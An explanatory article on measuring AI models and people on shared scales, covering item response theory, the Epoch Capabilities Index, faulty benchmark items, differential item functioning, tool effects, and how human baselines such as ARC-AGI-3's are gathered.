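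Item response theory can also separate models that have the same percentage score. Two models each got 83.3% on WinoGrande, but one had an estimated ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the first did better on the harder items. Rankings by ability were slightly more stable than rankings by percentage across random halves of a benchmark's items.

However, common-person linking can't connect a scale for people with a scale for AI models, because it needs test takers who appear on both. That connection has to come from items that both groups have answered.

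### The Rosetta Stone method

Many benchmarks publish only overall scores, not the answers to individual items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore treated each benchmark as if it were a single item. The team came from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their equation is

score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The formula is the two-parameter model with a percentage score in place of a right or wrong answer. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

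They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because the benchmarks can be compared only through models tested on several of them. To fix the zero point and the unit, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They call WinoGrande an anchor, but unlike anchor items, it doesn't link two groups of test takers.

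On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 2.65. The equation predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, respectively. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

Several checks suggest that the results don't depend much on the details of the method. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, and got a median rate of improvement of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Using other benchmarks to set the scale's zero and unit made little difference, and replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the data about equally well. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks for which AI companies report results than on those for which they don't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

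The method has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges:

- A single number can't describe a model that is good at some things and poor at others. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.
- Newer benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet.
- Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the result, although the questions would be the same.
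- Many of the results came from outside sources that didn't use the same harness for every model.

Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as results come in. The index covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, also estimates the uncertainty of each score and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

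A benchmark's slope affects how much a model's expected score rises as its capability increases. WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, an earlier puzzle benchmark from the same series as ARC-AGI-3, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A 20-point gain on one benchmark can therefore reflect the same improvement in capability as a 47-point gain on the other.

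Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that index values mean nothing in isolation and that a model's score can shift when results for other models are added. Scores from separately fitted versions of the index aren't interchangeable either. Anthropic built its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a third-party reference page, says Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because the internal and public data have too little in common.

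### Where people would go on the scale

The Rosetta Stone fit uses results from 179 test takers, all of them AI models, and Epoch AI also fits its index only to models' results. The index had no human baseline at launch, according to a reply in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A score of 150 on the index therefore means "as capable as GPT-5" and doesn't correspond to any level of human ability.

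The Rosetta Stone paper uses human data only after fitting its capability scores. Ho and colleagues compared those scores with time horizons, which measure how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This helps to interpret the scale, but it doesn't show what capability score a person would get, because the human times only describe the length of the tasks.

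The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's first attempt to include people as test takers, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, put human baselines on the Rosetta Stone scale, with the caveat that matching experts there means matching their accuracy on closed-ended tasks. The Lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), explains why a single scale doesn't work well. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score near chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. With a single scale, the index's equation gives a test taker with higher capability a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it can't represent a person who is expected to beat an AI model on one benchmark and lose to it on another.

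For its single-scale version, the Lab dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI. This makes the fit more consistent, but it probably also makes people look weaker compared with AI models, because it removes many of the tests on which people do best.

The other version gives each test taker four abilities, so people and AI models can have different strengths. The Lab calls these abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering (older benchmarks that current models have mostly not taken). The test takers include nine human groups, from the average person to committees of experts. The data are very sparse, with only 6% of the possible scores available and about six scores for the average test taker.

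The Lab had to add assumptions to get the same four abilities from repeated runs. One assumption was that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. This seems reasonable, but the data could hardly have shown it, because unskilled people had mostly taken the easy benchmarks and experts had mostly taken the hard ones.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those six, the best AI models have likely passed the average person in fluid intelligence, but in the other four they haven't. The four runs also place people much lower on agentic capabilities, so AI models would soon pass every human group. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well, so we can't determine from the existing data which is right. More human results on the same benchmarks as current AI models would help most, particularly for agentic tasks, where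 the human scores come from only a few measurements.

### One test taker or several?

When an AI model had several scores on one benchmark because it was tested under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. They also left out results from harnesses that developers had built specially for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because such harnesses are rarely used on other benchmarks and could make a model look better than it generally is.

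The index follows a similar rule. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index combines results across settings such as reasoning effort and keeps each model's highest score on each benchmark, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A model's coding score may therefore come from one setting and its mathematics score from another. The rule also favours models that testers have tried at many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck.

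The rule could matter a great deal when harnesses differ, as they did for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. Suppose a benchmark had those two results and the same slope on the index as ARC-AGI. Taken alone, the lower score would put Astra's capability about 2.5 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and the higher score would put it about 33 points above. That difference of about 30 points is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In a real fit, results from other benchmarks would shrink the difference considerably, because a score so close to 100% is weak evidence of exactly how capable a model is. But keeping only the higher score would hide the effect of the harness.

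*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead treats each level of reasoning effort as a separate test taker. An analyst could treat harnesses the same way by entering Astra twice, once with each harness. The difference between the two estimated abilities would measure how much the harness helps. But both versions would need results on several other benchmarks, and most harness comparisons cover only one.

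### Faulty items

Some benchmark items have wrong answer keys, and item response theory can help to find them. The usual method is to add a fourth parameter, d, for the highest chance of success that any test taker can reach:

P = c + (d − c) ÷ [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

On a sound item, d is close to 1, since very able test takers nearly always get it right. If d is low, even the best test takers often give answers that don't match the key. The item may be extremely hard, or the key may be wrong.

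Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 AI models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some benchmarks require choosing the best of several responses, and others are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. For each item, they fitted one curve with d set to 1 and another with d set to 0, then checked which better fit the observed answers. If the second curve fits better, more capable models are more likely to disagree with the answer key.

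This flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key, according to reference labels. Among all flagged items, 81% had either a wrong key or no clearly best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. The key for one question about business etiquette in Japan said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

The 95% figure needs some caution because the reference labels also came from AI. GPT-5.4 assigned them after combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake on an item, they will disagree with a correct key, and a strong model acting as judge may make that mistake too. A simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, did nearly as well, with 91.5% in the top 200.

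Land and Bikel also read flagged items to see where the errors came from. Most often, the benchmark's construction rules had marked a response as correct for meeting a formal requirement, even though another response was better. Other errors came from older datasets that later benchmarks had copied without checking. A third group of items had no single best answer.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, examined 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found that the difficulty of even the hardest items rarely exceeded 1, while the best AI models had abilities above 3. A model whose ability is two units above an item's difficulty gets it right 88% of the time if the item has full discrimination and no fault, so such items do little to separate the best models. The study also found signs that many items had leaked into training data. It used only 12 AI models, so the four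 parameters for each item come from 12 right or wrong answers, which makes the estimates for single items less reliable than the conclusions about whole benchmarks.

When the share of faulty items is known, analysts can correct the overall score. Epoch AI estimates that 40% of the problems are faulty in the hardest tier of the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. If faulty problems earn no credit, a perfect mathematician would score about 60%, so dividing by 60% corrects a score of 45% to 75%. This correction can be wrong if a model has learned the faulty answers.

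Wrong answer keys can help reveal leaks. A model that reasons well should disagree with a wrong key, so frequent agreement suggests that it has seen the answers. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a type of model that scores other models' responses during training, agreed with the key on 78% of the items they had identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. The model's training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

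## When the same question measures something different

An anchor item can link people and AI models only if it works the same way for both. Long multiplication tests arithmetic when done on paper, but little more than typing when done with a calculator. Psychometricians, who measure abilities with tests, have checked for decades whether questions measure the same thing in different groups of people. Researchers have recently begun to apply these checks to AI models.

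### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if test takers of the same ability have the same chance of every possible result, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a formal definition, which amounts to

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the answers, ξ (xi) for the ability, g for the group, and F for the distribution of answers at a given ability. If we know someone's ability, learning their group shouldn't change which answers we expect. One group can still score far higher than the other, as long as the whole difference comes from ability.

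Researchers usually check this in stages, with a simple equation for each item:

score on item i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error

The intercept, α, is the expected score at an ability of zero. The loading, λ, is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. There are four levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance: the same items go together in both groups, so that, for example, all the algebra questions reflect one ability.
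- Metric invariance: the loadings are also equal, so an extra unit of ability has the same effect on answers in both groups.
- Scalar (or strong) invariance: the intercepts are also equal. Comparing the groups' averages requires this level.
- Strict invariance: the errors also vary by the same amount.

Suppose an item has a loading of 2 in both groups, but an intercept of 3 for people and 5 for AI models. A person with an ability of 1 will average 5 points, while a model with the same ability will average 7. The item has metric invariance but not scalar invariance, and the two-point gap doesn't reflect a difference in ability.

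A check can find this if the other items behave normally. But as with anchor items, it can't detect a tool that helps equally with every item, because the effect looks the same as greater ability.

### Testing a single item

Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in one item. It is uniform if the item favours the same group by the same amount at every ability level, and non-uniform if the size or direction of the advantage varies with ability.

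The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts test takers into bands by score and compares the groups within each band. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) used this method to compare groups of AI models on a safety benchmark and describes it as comparing like with like.

Suppose 100 people and 100 models take a science test without tools, and one question asks which way the last gear in a row will turn. Half of each group gets it right. The table sorts both groups by their scores on the other questions.

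| Score on the other questions | People right | People wrong | Models right | Models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 36 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 18 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| High | 8 | 2 | 36 | 24 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

People do better in every band: 40% against 20%, 60% against 40%, and 80% against 60%. The overall result is a tie only because more of the models are in the high band. The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

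odds ratio = Σ(A × D ÷ N) ÷ Σ(B × C ÷ N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of people who got the question right and wrong, C and D are the corresponding numbers for models, and N is the total. The top sum is 2.74 + 5.40 + 2.74 = 10.89 and the bottom sum is 1.03 + 2.40 + 1.03 = 4.46, so the odds ratio is 2.44. Among test takers with similar scores, the odds of a right answer are about 2.4 times as high for a person as for a model.

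The American testing organisation ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.1 here. Ignoring the sign, ETS treats values below 1 as negligible and calls DIF large if the value is at least 1.5 and significantly above 1. With so few test takers, the standard error for the gear question is 0.9, so its value is not significantly above 1 and its DIF counts as moderate. With ten times as many test takers and the same percentages, it would count as large.

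Logistic regression does the same job without bands:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

The review *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that β₂ tests for uniform DIF and β₃ for non-uniform DIF. The β₃ test is useful because the Mantel-Haenszel method can miss an item that favours models among weak test takers and people among strong ones, as the two effects cancel out. The gear question shows no sign of such a reversal, with odds ratios of 2.7, 2.3 and 2.7 in the three bands.

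Both methods match people and models on a score, so that score has to be fair. Suppose the models had a tool that helped with every question except the one about gears. The tool would put them in higher score bands than their ability warranted. They would then do worse on the gear question than people in the same band, so the question would seem biased against them. The analyst might remove it, even though it was the only question that measured the same thing in both groups.

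An item can show DIF without being faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 items written for American school tests and found that many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the tests covered by design. Chance also produces some false alarms when analysts test hundreds of items. To limit these, *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* simulated 5,000 sets of answers without any DIF and recorded the largest DIF statistic in each. It then set its cutoff so that only 5% of those values exceeded it.

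### When people's testing conditions change

Experiments on people show how much testing conditions can affect scores even when the questions stay the same. In 2015, most countries taking PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, switched from paper to computers. Before the switch, the organisers ran a trial that randomly assigned students to one version or the other. In *PISA 2015*, Jerrim, Micklewright and colleagues (2018) examined the trial results from Germany, Ireland and Sweden. Students did worse on the computer, in some subjects by about a fifth of a standard deviation. PISA's statisticians adjusted for this by linking the two versions through questions that seemed equally hard in both, which reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

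The effect of calculators varies more from question to question. Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 70 SAT mathematics questions to students from 275 high schools and let a random half use calculators. The calculators made some questions easier and some harder, and made no difference to others. Students who routinely used calculators in class tests gained more than those who didn't.

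*Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley, 2004) studied the effect of extra time by removing questions from 30-minute sections of the SAT and comparing results on the questions that remained. A verbal section, for example, went from 35 questions to 27 or 23. On a scale from 200 to 800, the extra time per question raised verbal scores by less than 10 points (at most about 0.1 standard deviations) and mathematics scores by less than 30 (at most about 0.3). Stronger students tended to gain more, and those with scores of 400 or lower gained nothing.

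These effects are modest, but they vary with the question and the student's ability and habits, so subtracting a fixed amount from scores to account for a calculator or extra time would be wrong for many test takers. An agent's testing conditions also usually differ from a person's by much more than a calculator or extra time.

### The differential-boost design

Schools face this problem when they give students with disabilities extra time or other help on tests. The help should remove an obstacle without giving an unfair advantage. To check this, researchers test students with and without disabilities, both with and without the help. If students with disabilities gain more, researchers call the difference a differential boost.

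*Test Accommodations for Students With Disabilities* (Sireci, Scarpati and Li, 2005) reviewed experiments of this kind. Extra time tended to help students both with and without disabilities, but students with disabilities gained more. Many researchers had expected it to help only the students who needed it.

The same design works for people and agents. Suppose both take a test with and without a code interpreter:

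| | Without the interpreter | With the interpreter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Agent | 50% | 80% | 30 points |

The agent is 10 points behind people when neither has the interpreter and 15 points ahead when both do, so the differential boost is 25 points in the agent's favour. A developer who gave the interpreter only to the agent would report that the agent was 20 points ahead.

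The right comparison depends on what the test is for, so the table alone doesn't show which one to use. If the test is meant to measure planning, and the agent kept failing because of arithmetic errors, then the interpreter removes an obstacle, much as large print does for a student with poor eyesight. If it's meant to measure arithmetic, the interpreter does the work being tested. Both explanations fit a boost of 25 points. Checking which questions improved would help tell them apart.

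People and agents also need slightly different procedures. An agent can answer the same questions twice, but people would remember them, so researchers have to split people into two random groups or use two equated forms of the test. People also need time to practise with the tool, as the calculator study suggests. Comparing gains in percentage points can mislead when one side already scores near 100%, because it has little room to improve. Comparing gains in log-odds reduces this problem.

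Researchers can vary some conditions for agents but not for people. They can have an agent play a game with or without access to its earlier reasoning, but they can't switch off a person's memory of the previous move. They can therefore measure how much memory helps the agent, but not how much it helps people.

### Do people and models find the same questions hard?

If questions work the same way for people and AI models, those that are hard for people should also be hard for models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using exam questions whose difficulty for students was already known. They gave the questions to 21 models and estimated each question's difficulty for them with the one-parameter model of item response theory. They then compared the difficulty rankings for students and models by rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings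 are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Test | Questions | Rank correlation between difficulty for people and for models | Questions that about 90% of models got right | The same share among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
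| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

The medical questions that students found hardest were only slightly harder for the models than the rest. On the other tests, the models tended to do worse on the questions that people found hard. Questions that people found easy but most models got wrong made up at most 1.3% of any test.

These correlations probably understate the agreement. For most of the medical questions, nearly every model answered correctly, so the estimated difficulty of each question depends on one or two failures. The SAT questions are also rated only as easy, medium or hard for people, which limits how closely any other ranking can match those ratings.

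But the models' results also differ from people's in ways this doesn't explain. Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models in the study, got 71% of the medical questions right but only 23% of the SAT mathematics questions. Few people who could pass a medical exam would do so badly at school mathematics.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, recorded the probability that each model assigned to the correct option, a measure less sensitive to very high scores than a count of right answers. They tested 18 models on 549 questions from NAEP, the American national school assessment, and 504 Cambridge reading questions, and compared the probabilities with the share of students who answered correctly.

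Agreement was strongest on Cambridge's easiest reading questions, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. It was weaker elsewhere. On some fourth-grade history questions, several models were more confident on the ones children found harder. Larger models showed no clear advantage.

*RIDE* (2025) found that AI models' average accuracy on competition mathematics problems tended to fall as human ratings of difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.52. This isn't directly comparable with the exam results because it uses people's ratings of how hard a problem looks, not their success rates.

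Changing the language of a question can also change its difficulty, even for the same models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of two benchmarks. The average rank correlation between difficulties in two languages was about 0.5 on both benchmarks. It was 0.72 for German and Russian on the mathematics benchmark, but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, the researchers traced the disagreement to particular items that became harder or easier in translation. The correlations between people and models in the exam results, at 0.13 to 0.39, were lower than the 0.5 average between languages, even though people and models answered the same questions.

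Sometimes researchers can identify what makes a question harder for one group. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that models did much worse on Japanese quiz questions when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people did about equally well with or without one. The people were answering in a buzzer contest, but this difference in conditions is unlikely to explain why a missing entry affected only the models.

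### When a model plays a person

Test developers have another reason to study these patterns, because if AI models could answer as people do, developers could try out new questions without recruiting anyone. The models in these studies imitate people, so the results don't measure the models' own ability, but they do show how closely a model's answers can match human ones.

*Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, September 2026) compared 6,245 Korean adults with 1,300 fictional people played by one AI model. Both groups answered questions about how well they could do 14 tasks on computers and mobile devices, such as sending files or removing malware. Song and Hong fitted a Rasch model (the one-parameter model, extended to four answer options) to the human answers, then placed the AI model's answers on the same scale.

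The order of difficulty was similar for the fictional and real people, with rank correlations of 0.79 for computers and 0.68 for mobile devices. But each scale has only seven questions, so even 0.79 is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to almost perfect agreement. Relative to the other tasks, removing malware was about 1.8 units harder for the fictional people than for the real ones. That is about twice the gap in the gear question, which is 0.9 on the same kind of scale.

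The levels differed more than the order. Real people chose the lowest option, "not at all", for 21.5% of the computer questions, while the AI model did so for 0.2%. The model's average on the computer scale was 2.4 units higher than the human average. Yet its answers were about as consistent as people's, so a standard reliability check wouldn't have revealed the problem. The AI answers are self-ratings by one model under many descriptions, and Song and Hong don't present the comparison as a formal test of DIF. The study is better evidence about imitation than about whether people and AI models could be measured on the same ability scale.

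A model can imitate people much better when the prompt describes them in more detail. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 questions on subtracting fractions that 536 pupils had answered. When the prompt only told Gemini 3.0 Flash to answer as a typical pupil, the questions' order of difficulty for the model correlated at 0.24 with their order for the pupils. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the prompt also listed which of five skills each imaginary pupil had mastered, and to 0.90, the best result among eight set-ups, when the mix of skills matched the real pupils'.

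Here the same model produced very different orders of difficulty under different instructions. Anyone who reports that questions are equally hard for people and a model therefore has to say what role the model was playing. General instructions to act as a weak student have much less effect. In the study by Li, Chen and colleagues, such instructions typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

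### A hundred models may not be a hundred test takers

Statistical tests for DIF usually assume that test takers answer independently. AI models often don't, because many are versions of the same model or learned from similar data. *RIDE* estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from 35 models and then from only the 11 Qwen models among them. The Qwen-only estimates correlated poorly with both the models' overall accuracy and human ratings.

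Suppose the 100 models in the gear example came from ten families of ten, and the correlation between answers within a family was 0.8. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.8 = 8.2, so the models would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. The difference between people and models could then easily be due to chance, and adding more versions of the same models would hardly help.

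Even when a sample is large, it is unclear which models it represents. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them based on a few originals. Researchers haven't agreed on what a representative sample would be, or on whether to treat one model as an individual or as a whole population. They can avoid the question by testing one agent many times, but the result then applies only to that agent.

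### The case against giving human tests to AI

In a July 2025 paper, revised in May 2026, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to evaluate AI and instead develop tests specifically for it. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so the reading doesn't mean what it would for a person.

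Their argument starts with how developers make a psychological test. Developers choose an ability or trait, write questions that should reflect it, and try them on a sample of the people they want to measure. They keep the questions whose answers vary together in the expected way, then check that scores predict something outside the test. All this evidence is about people, so it doesn't show that a high score predicts the same things about an AI model.

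The bar exam, which lawyers must pass to practise in the United States, illustrates the risk. Researchers reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had passed it. A federal judge later penalised three lawyers for citing cases that AI had made up. A human lawyer who passes the exam has probably also learned not to invent cases, so the exam doesn't need to test for this. People can't infer an AI model's unmeasured skills from its measured ones in the same way.

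Similar average scores don't show that a questionnaire measures the same thing in AI models and people. On a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5, people's averages are often close to 3. Such questionnaires usually mix statements with their opposites and reverse the scoring for the opposites. A model that always gives the same answer can therefore average about 3 and appear to have a typical human personality.

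*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave a 44-item questionnaire to models imitating particular people. In nine comparisons between pairs of models, the loadings (how strongly each item is related to the trait it is meant to measure) differed significantly for 15 to 23 items.

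Sühr and colleagues also tested invariance directly by giving GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and comparing the loadings with those from 470 people. For a statement about being inventive, the loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers to that statement and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's.

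This experiment supports their position less than it seems to. It compares answers from 470 people with repeated answers from one model, GPT-4. Differences between GPT-4's runs are mostly random, so a personality trait would explain little of them even if different models did have stable personalities. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 items, so the analysis had to leave those items out. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is debatable, and report that they also found no invariance when they created variation in other ways.

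Their general argument doesn't depend on this experiment, though. Anyone who claims that a test measures the same ability in people and models needs evidence for it, and the exam studies provide little. The argument is weakest where it moves from personality tests to all human tests. Answers to a personality questionnaire are self-descriptions that matter only as signs of something else, but a mathematics problem has a right answer, and solving it can be useful whatever ability the solver used.

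### Comparing success rates without a shared ability

If invariance fails, researchers can still compare how often people and agents succeed at particular tasks. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the 667 medical licensing questions right in the study by Li, Chen and colleagues. That is true whether or not the questions measure the same ability in GPT-5 and medical students, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could treat patients. Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks can rank models and that comparing models with people can offer insight into what models can do.

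Success rates can also support predictions about tasks nobody has tried, if the tested tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter. Suppose an insurer draws 4,000 claims at random from last year's files and gives them to both its staff and an agent. The agent handles 86% correctly and the staff 83%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to luck. The insurer can expect the agent to do better on similar claims under the same conditions, even if the agent and the staff rely on different abilities.

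The result may not hold for a different mix of claims. Suppose 80% of the sample were routine, and the success rates were:

| | Routine claims | Unusual claims | 80% routine | 50% routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 95% | 50% | 86% | 72.5% |
| Staff | 85% | 75% | 83% | 80% |

If half the claims were unusual, the staff would be 7.5 points ahead. An overall score therefore applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Another insurer can work out the result for its own mix of claims if it has separate rates for each type.

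## How human baselines are measured

The insurer knows which people to compare its agent with because its staff already do the job, but benchmark developers have to choose. They compare an agent's score with a human baseline, which is a measured human result. That baseline depends on whom they test, under what conditions, and which number they take from the results. Many developers don't test people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 146 papers had a human baseline and 305 did not.

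A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found common faults in existing human baselines: small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and results without a margin of error. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the source of this summary, adds that the participants are often graduate students, collaborators or online workers.

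Three visual benchmarks show how much baselines vary. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, describe the people behind each one:

| Benchmark | People tested | Conditions | Human result used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameWorld (browser games) | Two computer science graduate students, one new to the games and one practised | 100 actions per task, as for agents | The newcomer's score |
| AI GameStore (browser games) | 106 people recruited online | Two minutes per game | The median for each game |
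| BabyVision (visual puzzles) | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | All 388 questions | Average accuracy |

An agent that passes the human baseline on GameWorld has done better than one student.

### Choosing the people

On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, most people score near chance and experts in the subject average about 70%. A model that scored 50% would be far above most people but far below the experts, so "human level" means little on GPQA without a named comparison group.

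*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and giving them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Such a sample suits claims about people in general, but for a claim about a particular job, the people who do that job are a better comparison.

Representative samples are expensive, so Romero and colleagues try to estimate what one would show. They start with questions that a known group has answered, such as the pupils in an international school test. They describe that group and the world's population to a language model, give it the group's success rate, and ask what share of the world's population would get the question right. They then convert that share, p, into a difficulty level:

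level = −log_B(p)

With the base B set to 10, a question that 10% of people would get right is at level 1, and one that 1% would get right is at level 2. A score on this scale would mean the same thing on every benchmark, which isn't true of current human baselines. Romero and colleagues checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of the whole sample, and the best version had small errors. But nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so the final step of extrapolating from the sample to everyone is untested.

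Readers can allow for an unusual sample if the developer describes it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also recommends that developers justify any human statistic that is neither the average nor the same measure they use for the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, including the parts that don't concern human baselines. All three reports gave several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and some details were missing from all three.

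### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

ARC Prize's human study is much better than most. By August 2025, more than 1,200 people had played the Foundation's three preview games online. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), it decided not to use those results for scoring because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in. Instead, it planned a controlled study with more than 200 people and eventually tested more than twice that number.

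ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study held in person at a testing centre in San Francisco. The Foundation recruited members of the public with varied ages, jobs, incomes and education, but didn't try to match any particular population. Staff never mentioned ARC Prize or AI. Participants got the same short prompt as the AI models and the same information about the available actions.

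In the 90-minute sessions, people played each game once and had a single attempt to beat it, so the results show how well they learned something new. They received a fixed payment on top of the $5 for each game they solved. The Foundation's paper and its post about the study disagree on several details:

| | Paper | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 | 458 |
| Fixed payment | $115 to $140 | About $130 |
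| Sessions | Three days a week | Weekly |
| People per game | Exactly 10 | 10 to 15 on 24 of the public games, 54 on the other |

The payment figures are consistent, since $130 is within the paper's range. The Foundation doesn't explain the other differences. The number of participants hardly affects the results, but the number of people per game matters for the claim that people can solve every game.

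In *ARC-AGI-3*, most people who failed a game stopped well before the 30-minute limit. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, and the median successful one lasted 8.1. People who failed had presumably lost the game or given up. Giving up cost them at most a $5 bonus, and they may have expected to do better on the next game. The failure rate may therefore partly reflect how persistent people were, and a larger bonus might have lowered it.

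### What "humans can solve 100%" means

ARC Prize revised or dropped any game that fewer than two testers finished, so the human figure of 100% results from how games were selected for the benchmark. It doesn't mean that any one person solved every game, since the average participant tried only about six.

The ARC Prize Foundation lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) succeeded. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the attempts and was harder than average. Giving every game equal weight raises the rate to 45%. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, while only two out of 14 finished bp35. With so few players, the share of the public who could finish bp35 might be anywhere from about 4% to 40%.

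People did better on individual levels, completing roughly 63% of them. The paper reports 1,614 completed levels in 340 attempts at the public games, and the total would have been about 2,500 if everyone had finished every level.

Under a two-person rule, whether a game counts as solvable also depends on how many people try it. If one person in ten can finish a game, a panel of ten has about a 26% chance of including at least two who do, while a panel of 54 has a 98% chance.

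The same rule would inflate an agent's score. Suppose an agent finished each game on 42% of its runs, about the same rate as people on the public games. With ten runs per game, it would finish about 96% of the games at least twice, which counts as solving them under the rule used for people.

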